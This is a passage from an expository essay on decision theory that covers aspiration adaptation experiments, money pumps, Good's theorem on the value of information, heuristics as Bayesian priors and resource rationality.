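In another task, 57 programs set the price and quality of a monopolist's product, and earned about 32% less than the optimum on average. The judges classified about 77% of the programs as consistent with the theory, but nearly half of these searched for a good price while setting quality by a fixed formula. Rosenfeld and Kraus label such cases trivial, and without them the share of consistent programs falls to 39%. Both tasks had a single measurable objective, so they provide evidence that people pursue goals one after another, but not that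 people cannot compare those goals.

The 2009 paper only classified strategies, but *Using Aspiration Adaptation Theory to Improve Learning* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011) tested whether the theory helps to predict behaviour. Rosenfeld and Kraus recorded nearly 5,000 decisions by 41 people who played the television task themselves. Always predicting that the person would continue searching was right 79% of the time. A single price limit, averaged from only 50 purchases, did better and was almost as accurate as a decision tree trained on all the data. Even limits based on ten purchases were right at least 82% of the time. But adding the theory's information to the decision tree did not significantly improve its predictions, probably because the tree had already learned the same pattern.

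The theory helped more with negotiations. In one exercise, pairs of people negotiated a job contract covering six issues, such as salary and working hours. In another, they represented England and Zimbabwe in talks about tobacco.

| Method of predicting the next offer | Job contract | Tobacco talks |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 63.6% | 53.5% |
| Equilibrium strategies | 39.5% and 59.6% | 43.1% and 45.6% |
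| Decision tree | 69.8% | 56.0% |
| Decision tree with information from the theory | 74.5% | 62.8% |

The added information was whether people usually changed their position on a given issue at that stage of the talks, so the improvement supports the idea that people take up issues in a typical order. It provides little evidence about the rest of the theory. This order did not follow the official weights. The size of the tobacco fund carried half the total weight, yet people changed their position on other aid programmes more often. This doesn't necessarily mean they cared more about aid, since negotiators may hold firm on the issue that matters most to them.

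The pattern was less common when people only described a strategy in words. In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011), judges found it in about 28 of 53 descriptions for the television task and 15 of 20 for the monopoly.

### How small errors change the choice

A small error in a weight can change a choice completely. If profit and market share can total 7 steps, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum chooses (7, 0) with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, but (0, 7) with weights of 0.49 and 0.51. However, a small error can only cause a small loss by the agent's own standard, because the choice switches only where two options are nearly equal in value. If the second pair of weights is correct, (7, 0) is worth 3.43 and (0, 7) is worth 3.57. The agent can also avoid the jump by using a score with diminishing returns. If it maximizes the weighted sum of the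 logarithms of the two goals, the same change in weights moves its choice only from about (3.6, 3.4) to (3.4, 3.6).

The effect of an error in a priority order is less predictable. Under strict priority, misjudging a goal's weight doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same, so an agent that gives a goal 60% of the importance when it deserves 70% still makes the same choices. But if two goals are almost equally important, a slight misjudgement can reverse their order. An agent that wrongly puts the second goal first will choose an option that scores (0, 9.1) on the two goals over one that scores (10, 9), although almost any weighting of the goals would favour (10, 9).

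Minimum levels are reliable only when options are far from them. With a minimum of 3 on both goals, an agent rejects (10, 2.9) and accepts (3, 3), giving up 7 points on one goal for 0.1 on the other. If the agent's measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, it will wrongly reject (4, 4) only about 5% of the time, but its decision about (10, 2.9) is close to a coin toss. Errors become more likely with more goals. With ten goals, an option that exceeds every minimum by a full point is still wrongly rejected 21% of the time.

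An agent avoids most of this problem if it ranks options by how far they fall short instead of rejecting every option that fails. But it then has to compare shortfalls on different goals, which again requires weights. A firm minimum makes more sense where falling slightly short is disastrous, as when a company must repay a loan in full.

Lowering a level after a failed search also gives some protection. The table shows the average total cost in the television task, calculated from the distribution of prices, for different price limits. In the last column, the buyer gives up after five shops and takes the cheapest television seen.

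| Price limit | No limit on shops | At most five shops |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,185 | 839 |
| 789 (optimal) | 789 | 832 |
| 1,000 | 870 | 876 |

A buyer who knows the distribution should search without limiting the number of shops. But a buyer who sets the price limit too low, at 600, will visit 44 shops on average before finding that price, and would save 346 by giving up after five. With the right price limit, giving up early costs only 43. The students knew the distribution, so their rule was a mistake, but it would be a sensible precaution for someone who might expect too low a price.

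In aspiration adaptation, a single error does little harm, but repeated errors can accumulate. Suppose a department wrongly reports that (4, 3) is no longer feasible. The company lowers market share to (4, 2), finds that it can raise profit, and stops at (5, 2). A second false alarm takes it to (6, 1) and a third to (7, 0). Each mistake lowers market share by a step because that is always the goal the company lowers. The solution is again to make market share more urgent when it is low, since the company would then return to (4, 3) after each false alarm.

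### Money pumps

Someone who ignores small salary differences prefers job B to A, C to B and A to C. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the classic objection to such cycles, the money pump, in 1955. An exploiter can charge this person for exchanging A for B, B for C and C for A, leaving them back with job A and less money. People who use selective integration are vulnerable to the same scheme. According to this argument, cyclic preferences are irrational because no sensible person would choose a sure loss.

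One reply is that the person can look ahead. Suppose they know they will be offered exactly three exchanges. If they accepted C in the second, they would exchange it for A in the third. They prefer B to A, their original job, so they refuse the second exchange and keep B, having paid only once.

Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz described a simpler pump in 2020 that works even on a person with foresight. The person can pay a small fee to take C now, or wait. If they wait, they can take B or wait again, and if they wait again, they can choose between A and C for free. They would choose A at the last step. They prefer B to A, so they would take B at the second step. And they prefer C to B, so they pay the fee for C at once, although they could have had C for free by waiting twice.

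An agent that can commit to a plan also escapes this pump. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can choose the best plan and carry it out even if it later prefers to deviate. Here the agent would wait twice and then take C, although it would prefer A by then. To choose this plan, the agent needs a way to rank whole plans, which its cyclic preferences do not provide.

A more practical reply is that few people meet such an exploiter, and those who do can stop trading when an option they gave up is offered back at a higher price. An agent may reasonably keep a quick procedure that occasionally produces cycles if the procedure saves more in ordinary choices than the agent loses to exploitation. This defence is weaker where exploiters can look for victims, as in financial markets.

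One way for an agent with several goals to ensure that it never trades its way back to its starting point is to accept an exchange only if it advances at least one goal and sets back none. If money is one of its goals, the agent will refuse to pay for a job that is better in some ways and worse in others. However, it will also refuse many worthwhile exchanges, such as giving up a week of holiday for twice the salary.

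### Whether consistency requires a utility function

Defenders of expected utility can object that these procedures are not real alternatives to it. If an agent can rank any finite set of options without cycles, we can number the options from worst to best, and the agent then chooses as if it were maximising these numbers. The agent that picked (4, 4) because of its minimum levels could equally have been maximising the lower of the two scores. If an agent's rankings of gambles also meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

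The objection is right about many cases, but no utility function can represent some consistent rankings. One example is strict priority when both goals can take any value between 0 and 1. For each value x of the first goal, (x, 1) must have a higher utility than (x, 0), which leaves a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, so each contains a different fraction. But there are more values of x than fractions, so no such function exists. This has little practical importance, because real measurements have limited precision. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the function 11x₁ + x₂ gives the same ranking as strict priority.

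The objection applies to elimination by aspects in a looser sense. On any single occasion, the shopper ranks the options consistently and could be maximising a utility function. But that function changes with the order of the aspects, so no single function explains all the shopper's choices.

Aspiration adaptation does not always maximise a single function of the goals. With the same limit of 7 steps, the company chose (4, 3) before the competitor came and (6, 1) after it left, and no function of profit and market share alone has a unique maximum at both points. Counting the company's history as part of each outcome would restore consistency, but then almost any behaviour would count as maximising something, and the objection would lose its force.

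A utility function that merely describes an agent's choices also does not help the agent make them. Someone who cannot say how much commuting an extra $1,000 is worth will not find out from a proof that their eventual choices will imply some figure. The agent can, however, use the proof to check decisions afterwards. If a manager's choices imply that a point of market share is worth $1 million in one year and $10 million in the next, and nothing relevant has changed, at least one of those decisions was probably a mistake.

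## Whether a fully Bayesian agent would do better

Most of the optimisers that lost to heuristics treated their estimates as exact or assumed their model was correct. Defenders of expected-utility maximisation object that these losses count only against careless versions of it. A full Bayesian agent would allow for errors in its estimates and its model, and it could also adopt any heuristic as its procedure. By its own probabilities, it therefore cannot expect any heuristic to do better than it does, and it will use tallying or selective integration if either has the highest expected utility.

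### Good's theorem

The idea that ignoring information can help seems to conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it decides.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with a bet that pays $1 if a horse called Red Rum wins and loses $1 otherwise. Suppose the agent gives Red Rum a 40% chance. The bet then loses 20 cents on average, so the agent declines it and gets nothing. A tipster then offers a free forecast. The agent thinks the forecast has a 30% chance of being favourable, which would raise Red Rum's chance to 75%. An unfavourable forecast would lower it to 25%. After a favourable forecast, the bet is worth 50 cents on average. After an unfavourable one, the agent can still decline. Listening is therefore worth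 0.3 × 50 = 15 cents.

For the proof, let e be a possible piece of news, P(e) its probability, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned e. An agent that decides now must pick one act for all possible news. An agent that waits can pick the best act for each piece:

max over a of [Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)] ≤ Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)], summed over all e.

The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because an agent that waits can still choose the act it would have chosen anyway. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that gives each state the tax system that maximises that state's income. Total income is then at least as high as under any single national system.

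Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem also covers an agent that receives no outside evidence and simply thinks for longer. Such an agent cannot expect free computation to hurt it, provided that it trusts its thinking, in the sense that it would adopt its later probabilities now if it knew what they would be. Skyrms also notes that Savage had already proved a version of the theorem and that Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner from 1931.

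### What the theorem assumes

Getting the information must take no time or attention, and it must not change anything else. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines a reader who can find out who the villain of a crime novel is before choosing between the novel and a biography. Finding out takes no time or attention, but it spoils the novel.

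Other people may also react to what the agent knows. Berg and Hoffrage (2009), in *Compressed Environments*, mention a crime witness who becomes a target because of what they saw. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can fail in games, where an agent's actions may change the probabilities of the states.

The agent must also be certain that it will use the information correctly. Skyrms describes a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst act. This person should refuse free information, and an agent that often misreads detailed messages should sometimes refuse it too. A fully Bayesian agent that foresees its own errors would also refuse it.

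*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not extend to agents without precise probabilities. Suppose an agent judges bets by their worst case over a set of probabilities, and can pay 40 cents for a bet that returns $1 if a fair coin has landed heads. The bet gains 10 cents on average. Before deciding, the agent can learn whether a second coin, of completely unknown bias, landed the same way. If it did, the first coin's chance of heads becomes equal to the second coin's, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and if it did not, the chance is just as uncertain. The agent will refuse the bet either way, so the free information costs it 10 cents on average. It could avoid this loss by committing to the bet beforehand.

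A subtler problem is that noisy perception can lead someone to buy a losing bet they would otherwise have declined. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. Someone who glances at it can only narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones, such as 51 to 53 when the hand is at 52. They can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even. Neither bet is worth buying before they look. After they look, two of the three remaining positions are odd if the true one is even, and even if it is odd, so they give the wrong answer a probability of two thirds and always buy the losing bet.

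This case requires that people cannot tell exactly which three positions they have narrowed the hand down to. If they could, they would know that it is at the middle one. If a glance instead gives a definite but noisy reading, and people know how noisy such readings are, the theorem applies again.

### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees a gain only on average and only according to the agent's own prior probabilities. If the tipster's forecasts are worthless, an agent that trusts them will bet 30% of the time and lose 6 cents on average, while an agent that ignores all tipsters will lose nothing.

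Prior beliefs can do the same kind of harm to an estimate. Suppose a quantity is 3 units higher than an agent expected, and the agent takes one reading of it with an error variance of 1. By the shrinkage formula, the agent's estimate lies between its prior expectation and the reading. A smaller prior variance means the agent is more confident in its expectation.

| Prior variance | Weight on the reading | Squared error the agent expects | Actual average squared error |
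|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 | 8.82 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No prior, reading only | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three Bayesian agents expect to do better than they would by using the reading alone, but only the one with the widest prior does. An agent that doubts its expectations will have a wide prior, which protects it here. However, it can only allow for doubts that have occurred to it.

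### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, worked out which prior beliefs would lead a Bayesian agent to make the same choices as the heuristics. For tallying, the agent knows each cue's direction but not its weight. Its prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with a spread of η. The agent updates this prior on past comparisons, then predicts using the average weights.

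If η is very large, the prior does little more than fix the signs, and the agent behaves much like regression. If η is very small, the data have almost no influence, and every weight stays near the prior average of 0.80η. The weights are then tiny but equal, and because only the sign of the total matters when comparing two objects, the agent chooses exactly as it would by tallying.

Take-the-best needs a more artificial model, which makes a separate prediction for each cue. Each prediction can draw on all the cues, but the prior penalises the use of any cue other than its own. Without a penalty, every prediction is the same as the one from regression. As the penalty grows without limit, each prediction comes to depend only on its own cue, with a weight of 2 × validity − 1. The agent then follows the most extreme prediction.

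In the Aston and Belford example, the university gets a weight of 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.6 in favour of Aston. The football club gets 0.4 and the motorway 0.3 in favour of Belford. The agent picks Aston, as take-the-best does. If it instead counted the predictions on each side, as tallying does, it would pick Belford.

The derivation is more convincing for tallying. In the second model, the strong prior explains only why the agent ignores the overlap between cues, and the rule of following the most extreme prediction is a separate assumption. Parpart and colleagues also acknowledge that this model is misspecified, because it treats a single outcome as several.

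### Ignoring information or giving it less weight

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had used in 1999. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and varied the strength of the prior. The first model predicted best with a prior of intermediate strength in all 20 data sets, whatever the sample size. Regression with the correct signs also beat tallying, which suggests that ordinary regression does badly on small samples partly because it gets some signs wrong.

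When the second model also had to learn the directions, the heuristics again beat regression. With 10 or 20 comparisons, tallying beat regression in 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best beat it in 18. But intermediate priors still did best in all or nearly all of the data sets.

Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, optimal, and that an agent should instead give unreliable information less weight. The difference grows as data accumulate, because an agent that tallies will keep its equal weights even after a million comparisons, while one with a prior of finite strength will eventually learn the true weights. On this account, heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly right, not because they are simple.

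The tests do not show that an agent could find the right strength beforehand, because the researchers tried about 20 strengths and identified the best by its accuracy on the test data. Its advantage is probably real, since each result is an average over 1,000 random splits of the data, but an agent would have to estimate the strength from experience. Experience with similar problems should help, as the best strength was roughly the same at all three sample sizes, though it may differ between fields.

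### When the best rule ignores a useful cue

Berg and Hoffrage describe cases in which even an agent with free information and unlimited computing power can ignore a cue that predicts the outcome. In their main example, a small society decides how much effort to spend on guarding its boat. After an attack by a rival group, theft is more likely, but the boat is worth less because fewer people are left to operate it. The best amount of effort is proportional to the risk of theft multiplied by the boat's value. If an attack doubles the risk from 20% to 40% and halves the value from 100 to 50, the product stays at 20, so the society should spend the same effort on guarding the boat whether or not there has been an attack.

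Such an exact balance is rare. If the value fell only to 60, the product would be 24 and the best level of effort would rise by a fifth. A group that cannot adjust its effort by such a small amount would still lose little by ignoring attacks.

The same act may also be best whatever the cue indicates. For example, time of day, location and lack of sleep all predict car accidents, but a driver can ignore all three and always wear a seat belt if it is worth wearing even on the safest trip.

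These cases are consistent with Good's theorem, which allows free information to be worth nothing. The heuristic does as well as the full calculation here, and better if looking at the cue takes any effort. However, someone must first establish that the cue makes no difference, and in the boat example that requires knowing both the risks and the values.

### Comparing methods without knowing the best one

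Explaining a heuristic's success in Bayesian terms requires comparing its assumptions with the true structure of the environment. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, argues that in large worlds nobody knows this structure or can put meaningful probabilities on it, so there is no optimal response to compare with. Researchers can still test which of several methods makes smaller errors on new cases. Brighton considers smaller errors enough to call one method more rational than another in that environment.

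In one of Brighton's examples, the police want to find the home of a burglar in Baltimore County from the locations of 15 burglaries. One model assumes that burglars strike less often the further they are from home. With all 15 locations, the model found the home almost exactly, while the average location was about 1.5 kilometres off. But with fewer than nine, the average location was the better guess, because it varied less from one sample to the next.

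Brighton also cites a study of 8,500 US banks by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros. All five standard indicators of a bank's condition helped explain past failures. But when the researchers had only small samples to estimate their models from, a single indicator of liquidity predicted new failures best.

In reply to Parpart and colleagues, Brighton argues that rewriting a heuristic as a Bayesian model does not explain why it works. Naive Bayes, for example, can succeed because its false assumption that cues are independent reduces its variance.

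Brighton is right that one can compare methods without knowing the optimum. But none of these examples includes a full Bayesian agent, so they don't show that a heuristic would beat one. The burglary model relied on a single assumed relationship. An agent that started from the average location and moved toward that model's answer as burglaries accumulated might have done well throughout.

Brighton also accuses Bayesian theorists of assuming that their model is unbiased and overlooking variance. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats one model as the truth, but not of Bayesian estimation in general, which introduces some bias toward the prior but lowers variance.

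Choosing methods by their past errors also assumes that new cases will resemble old ones. *Cognitive success* points out that no method of prediction is reliable in every environment, whether it relies on a prior or a heuristic. This idea goes back to the philosopher David Hume, and researchers have since proved it in several forms.

### The cost of thinking

A fully Bayesian agent would need enormous computing power. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and each additional fact doubles the number. Bayesian calculation can be faster when the facts depend on one another in simple ways, but no known exact method is fast in every case. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Robustness* that computing an equilibrium can be similarly hard, even for players who know everything about a game.

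Good's theorem no longer applies once thinking uses resources, so an agent has to decide whether a calculation is worth doing. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) treats the result of a calculation like information that the agent can buy. It first illustrates the value of ordinary information with an investor choosing between a stock and a bond. The stock yields 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise, an average of 2/3. The bond always yields 1, so the investor should buy the bond. Knowing beforehand how the stock would do would raise the investor's average return from 1 to 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3, so the information is worth 4/3.

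Now suppose that the investor can get this information from a calculation that costs 1, for a net gain of 1/3. If the thought needed to work out that the calculation is worthwhile costs another 1/2, the investor ends up 1/6 worse off than if they had bought the bond immediately. To avoid this, they would have to consider whether to think about whether to calculate, which takes still more thought. Because of this regress problem, any real agent must at some point follow a procedure that it has not justified by calculation, although evolution, training or experience may have given it a good one.

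The philosopher David Thorstad defends bounded rationality against this regress by separating whether a person thought about a decision sensibly from whether they chose the right act. An investor may be right to stop thinking and buy the bond even if the stock was the better purchase. They can also be right to stop without first rationally deciding to stop. Each question has its own standard, so judging the investor does not require an endless series of earlier decisions. This answers the regress as an objection to the idea of bounded rationality, but it doesn't tell the investor when to stop.

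### Resource rationality

In 2020 the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a middle position, resource rationality. They apply expected utility to the procedures an agent could use to make a decision instead of directly to its acts. In simplified form, the score of a procedure h is

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of the time and other resources that h uses].

The best procedure is the highest-scoring one that the agent's brain can carry out. For example, suppose someone compares two options by imagining how each would turn out. Each simulation has a 70% chance of favouring the better option, and the person chooses the option that most simulations favour. A correct choice is worth 10 and a wrong one 0.

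| Simulations | Chance of choosing correctly | Score if each costs 0.3 | Score if each costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 6.70 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 78% | 6.94 | 6.34 |
| 5 | 84% | 6.87 | 5.87 |

The accuracy-effort trade-off can be stated exactly here. If the effort of each simulation counts as a loss of 0.3, the person should stop after three simulations, and if it counts as a loss of 0.5, after one. More simulations would still improve the choice, but by less than the loss.

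Some heuristics may also approximate Bayesian inference. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) describes a study in which people used the timing of activations in a system to judge how its components affected one another. A model that approximates Bayesian inference by comparing simple counts matched people's judgements at least as well as exact Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did.

Experiments are needed to measure how much time and effort a procedure takes, because one that uses little information may still be slow. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) found that people were slower with take-the-best than with tallying and did worse with it under time pressure, even though take-the-best uses fewer cues. Focusing on the right cue takes attention. When the researchers changed the display to make the search easier, the result reversed.

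Brighton objects that theories like resource rationality reduce bounded rationality to a shortage of computing power and neglect the shortage of information. A bank regulator with a faster computer still would not know how likely a new kind of crisis is. Identifying the procedure with the highest score requires already knowing the environment well enough to calculate expected utilities in it. Resource rationality therefore solves the problem of limited computing power better than the problem of large worlds.

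### Choosing the right heuristic

An agent that uses heuristics has a similar problem, because it must find out which rule suits which environment. In 2018 Maria Otworowska and colleagues proved that putting together a set of simple rules that does well enough in a given environment is computationally intractable in general. With five rules and 20 kinds of situation, for instance, there are 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) ways to assign one rule to each kind of situation.

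If the agent can recognise each kind of situation and test the rules in each one separately, it needs only 100 tests. The problem is much harder if the choices depend on one another, for example when the agent can have only a few rules and needs some of them to tell the situations apart. The proof concerns the general problem, so many particular environments may be easy. Still, finding a heuristic may take a great deal of computation even if following it takes almost none.

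An agent can also learn from experience which strategy to use. In Lieder and Griffiths's 2017 model, the agent uses the features of a problem to estimate how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. Nobandegani and colleagues suspect that the model would do badly where these estimates are poor, but they did not test this.

They argue that a theory of rational thinking should require robustness as well as good results and little computation. They consider simplicity insufficient and cite a formula with a single adjustable number that can fit any set of points as closely as one likes, but is extremely sensitive to small errors in that number.

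Nobandegani and colleagues present their own earlier model as an example of a robust one. It models people who choose between a gamble and a sure amount by imagining a few outcomes. The simulated person plans for a certain number of outcomes but may have time to imagine more or fewer. When the simulated person imagined two, their choices were almost the same whether they had planned for one, two or vastly more. In every case the model reproduced a well-known human pattern, in which people gamble on unlikely gains but prefer a sure amount to a likely gain, and do the reverse with losses.

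This shows that a model built on rational principles can tolerate large errors in one of its settings. But the test measured whether the model's choices stayed the same, not whether they were good, so a model that rejected every gamble would also pass.

Another approach is to learn a prior from many examples. In 2025 Akshay Jagadish and colleagues used a large language model to generate realistic learning and decision tasks, then trained another model on them so that it learned their typical structure. Across 15 experiments, the trained model predicted people's behaviour better than several established models. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows the right prior, since researchers can estimate one from tasks like those people face. However, the generated tasks may differ from real ones, and a model that predicts people's choices well may not make good decisions itself. The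 learned prior can also be as wrong as any other if the environment changes in a way that none of the tasks included.
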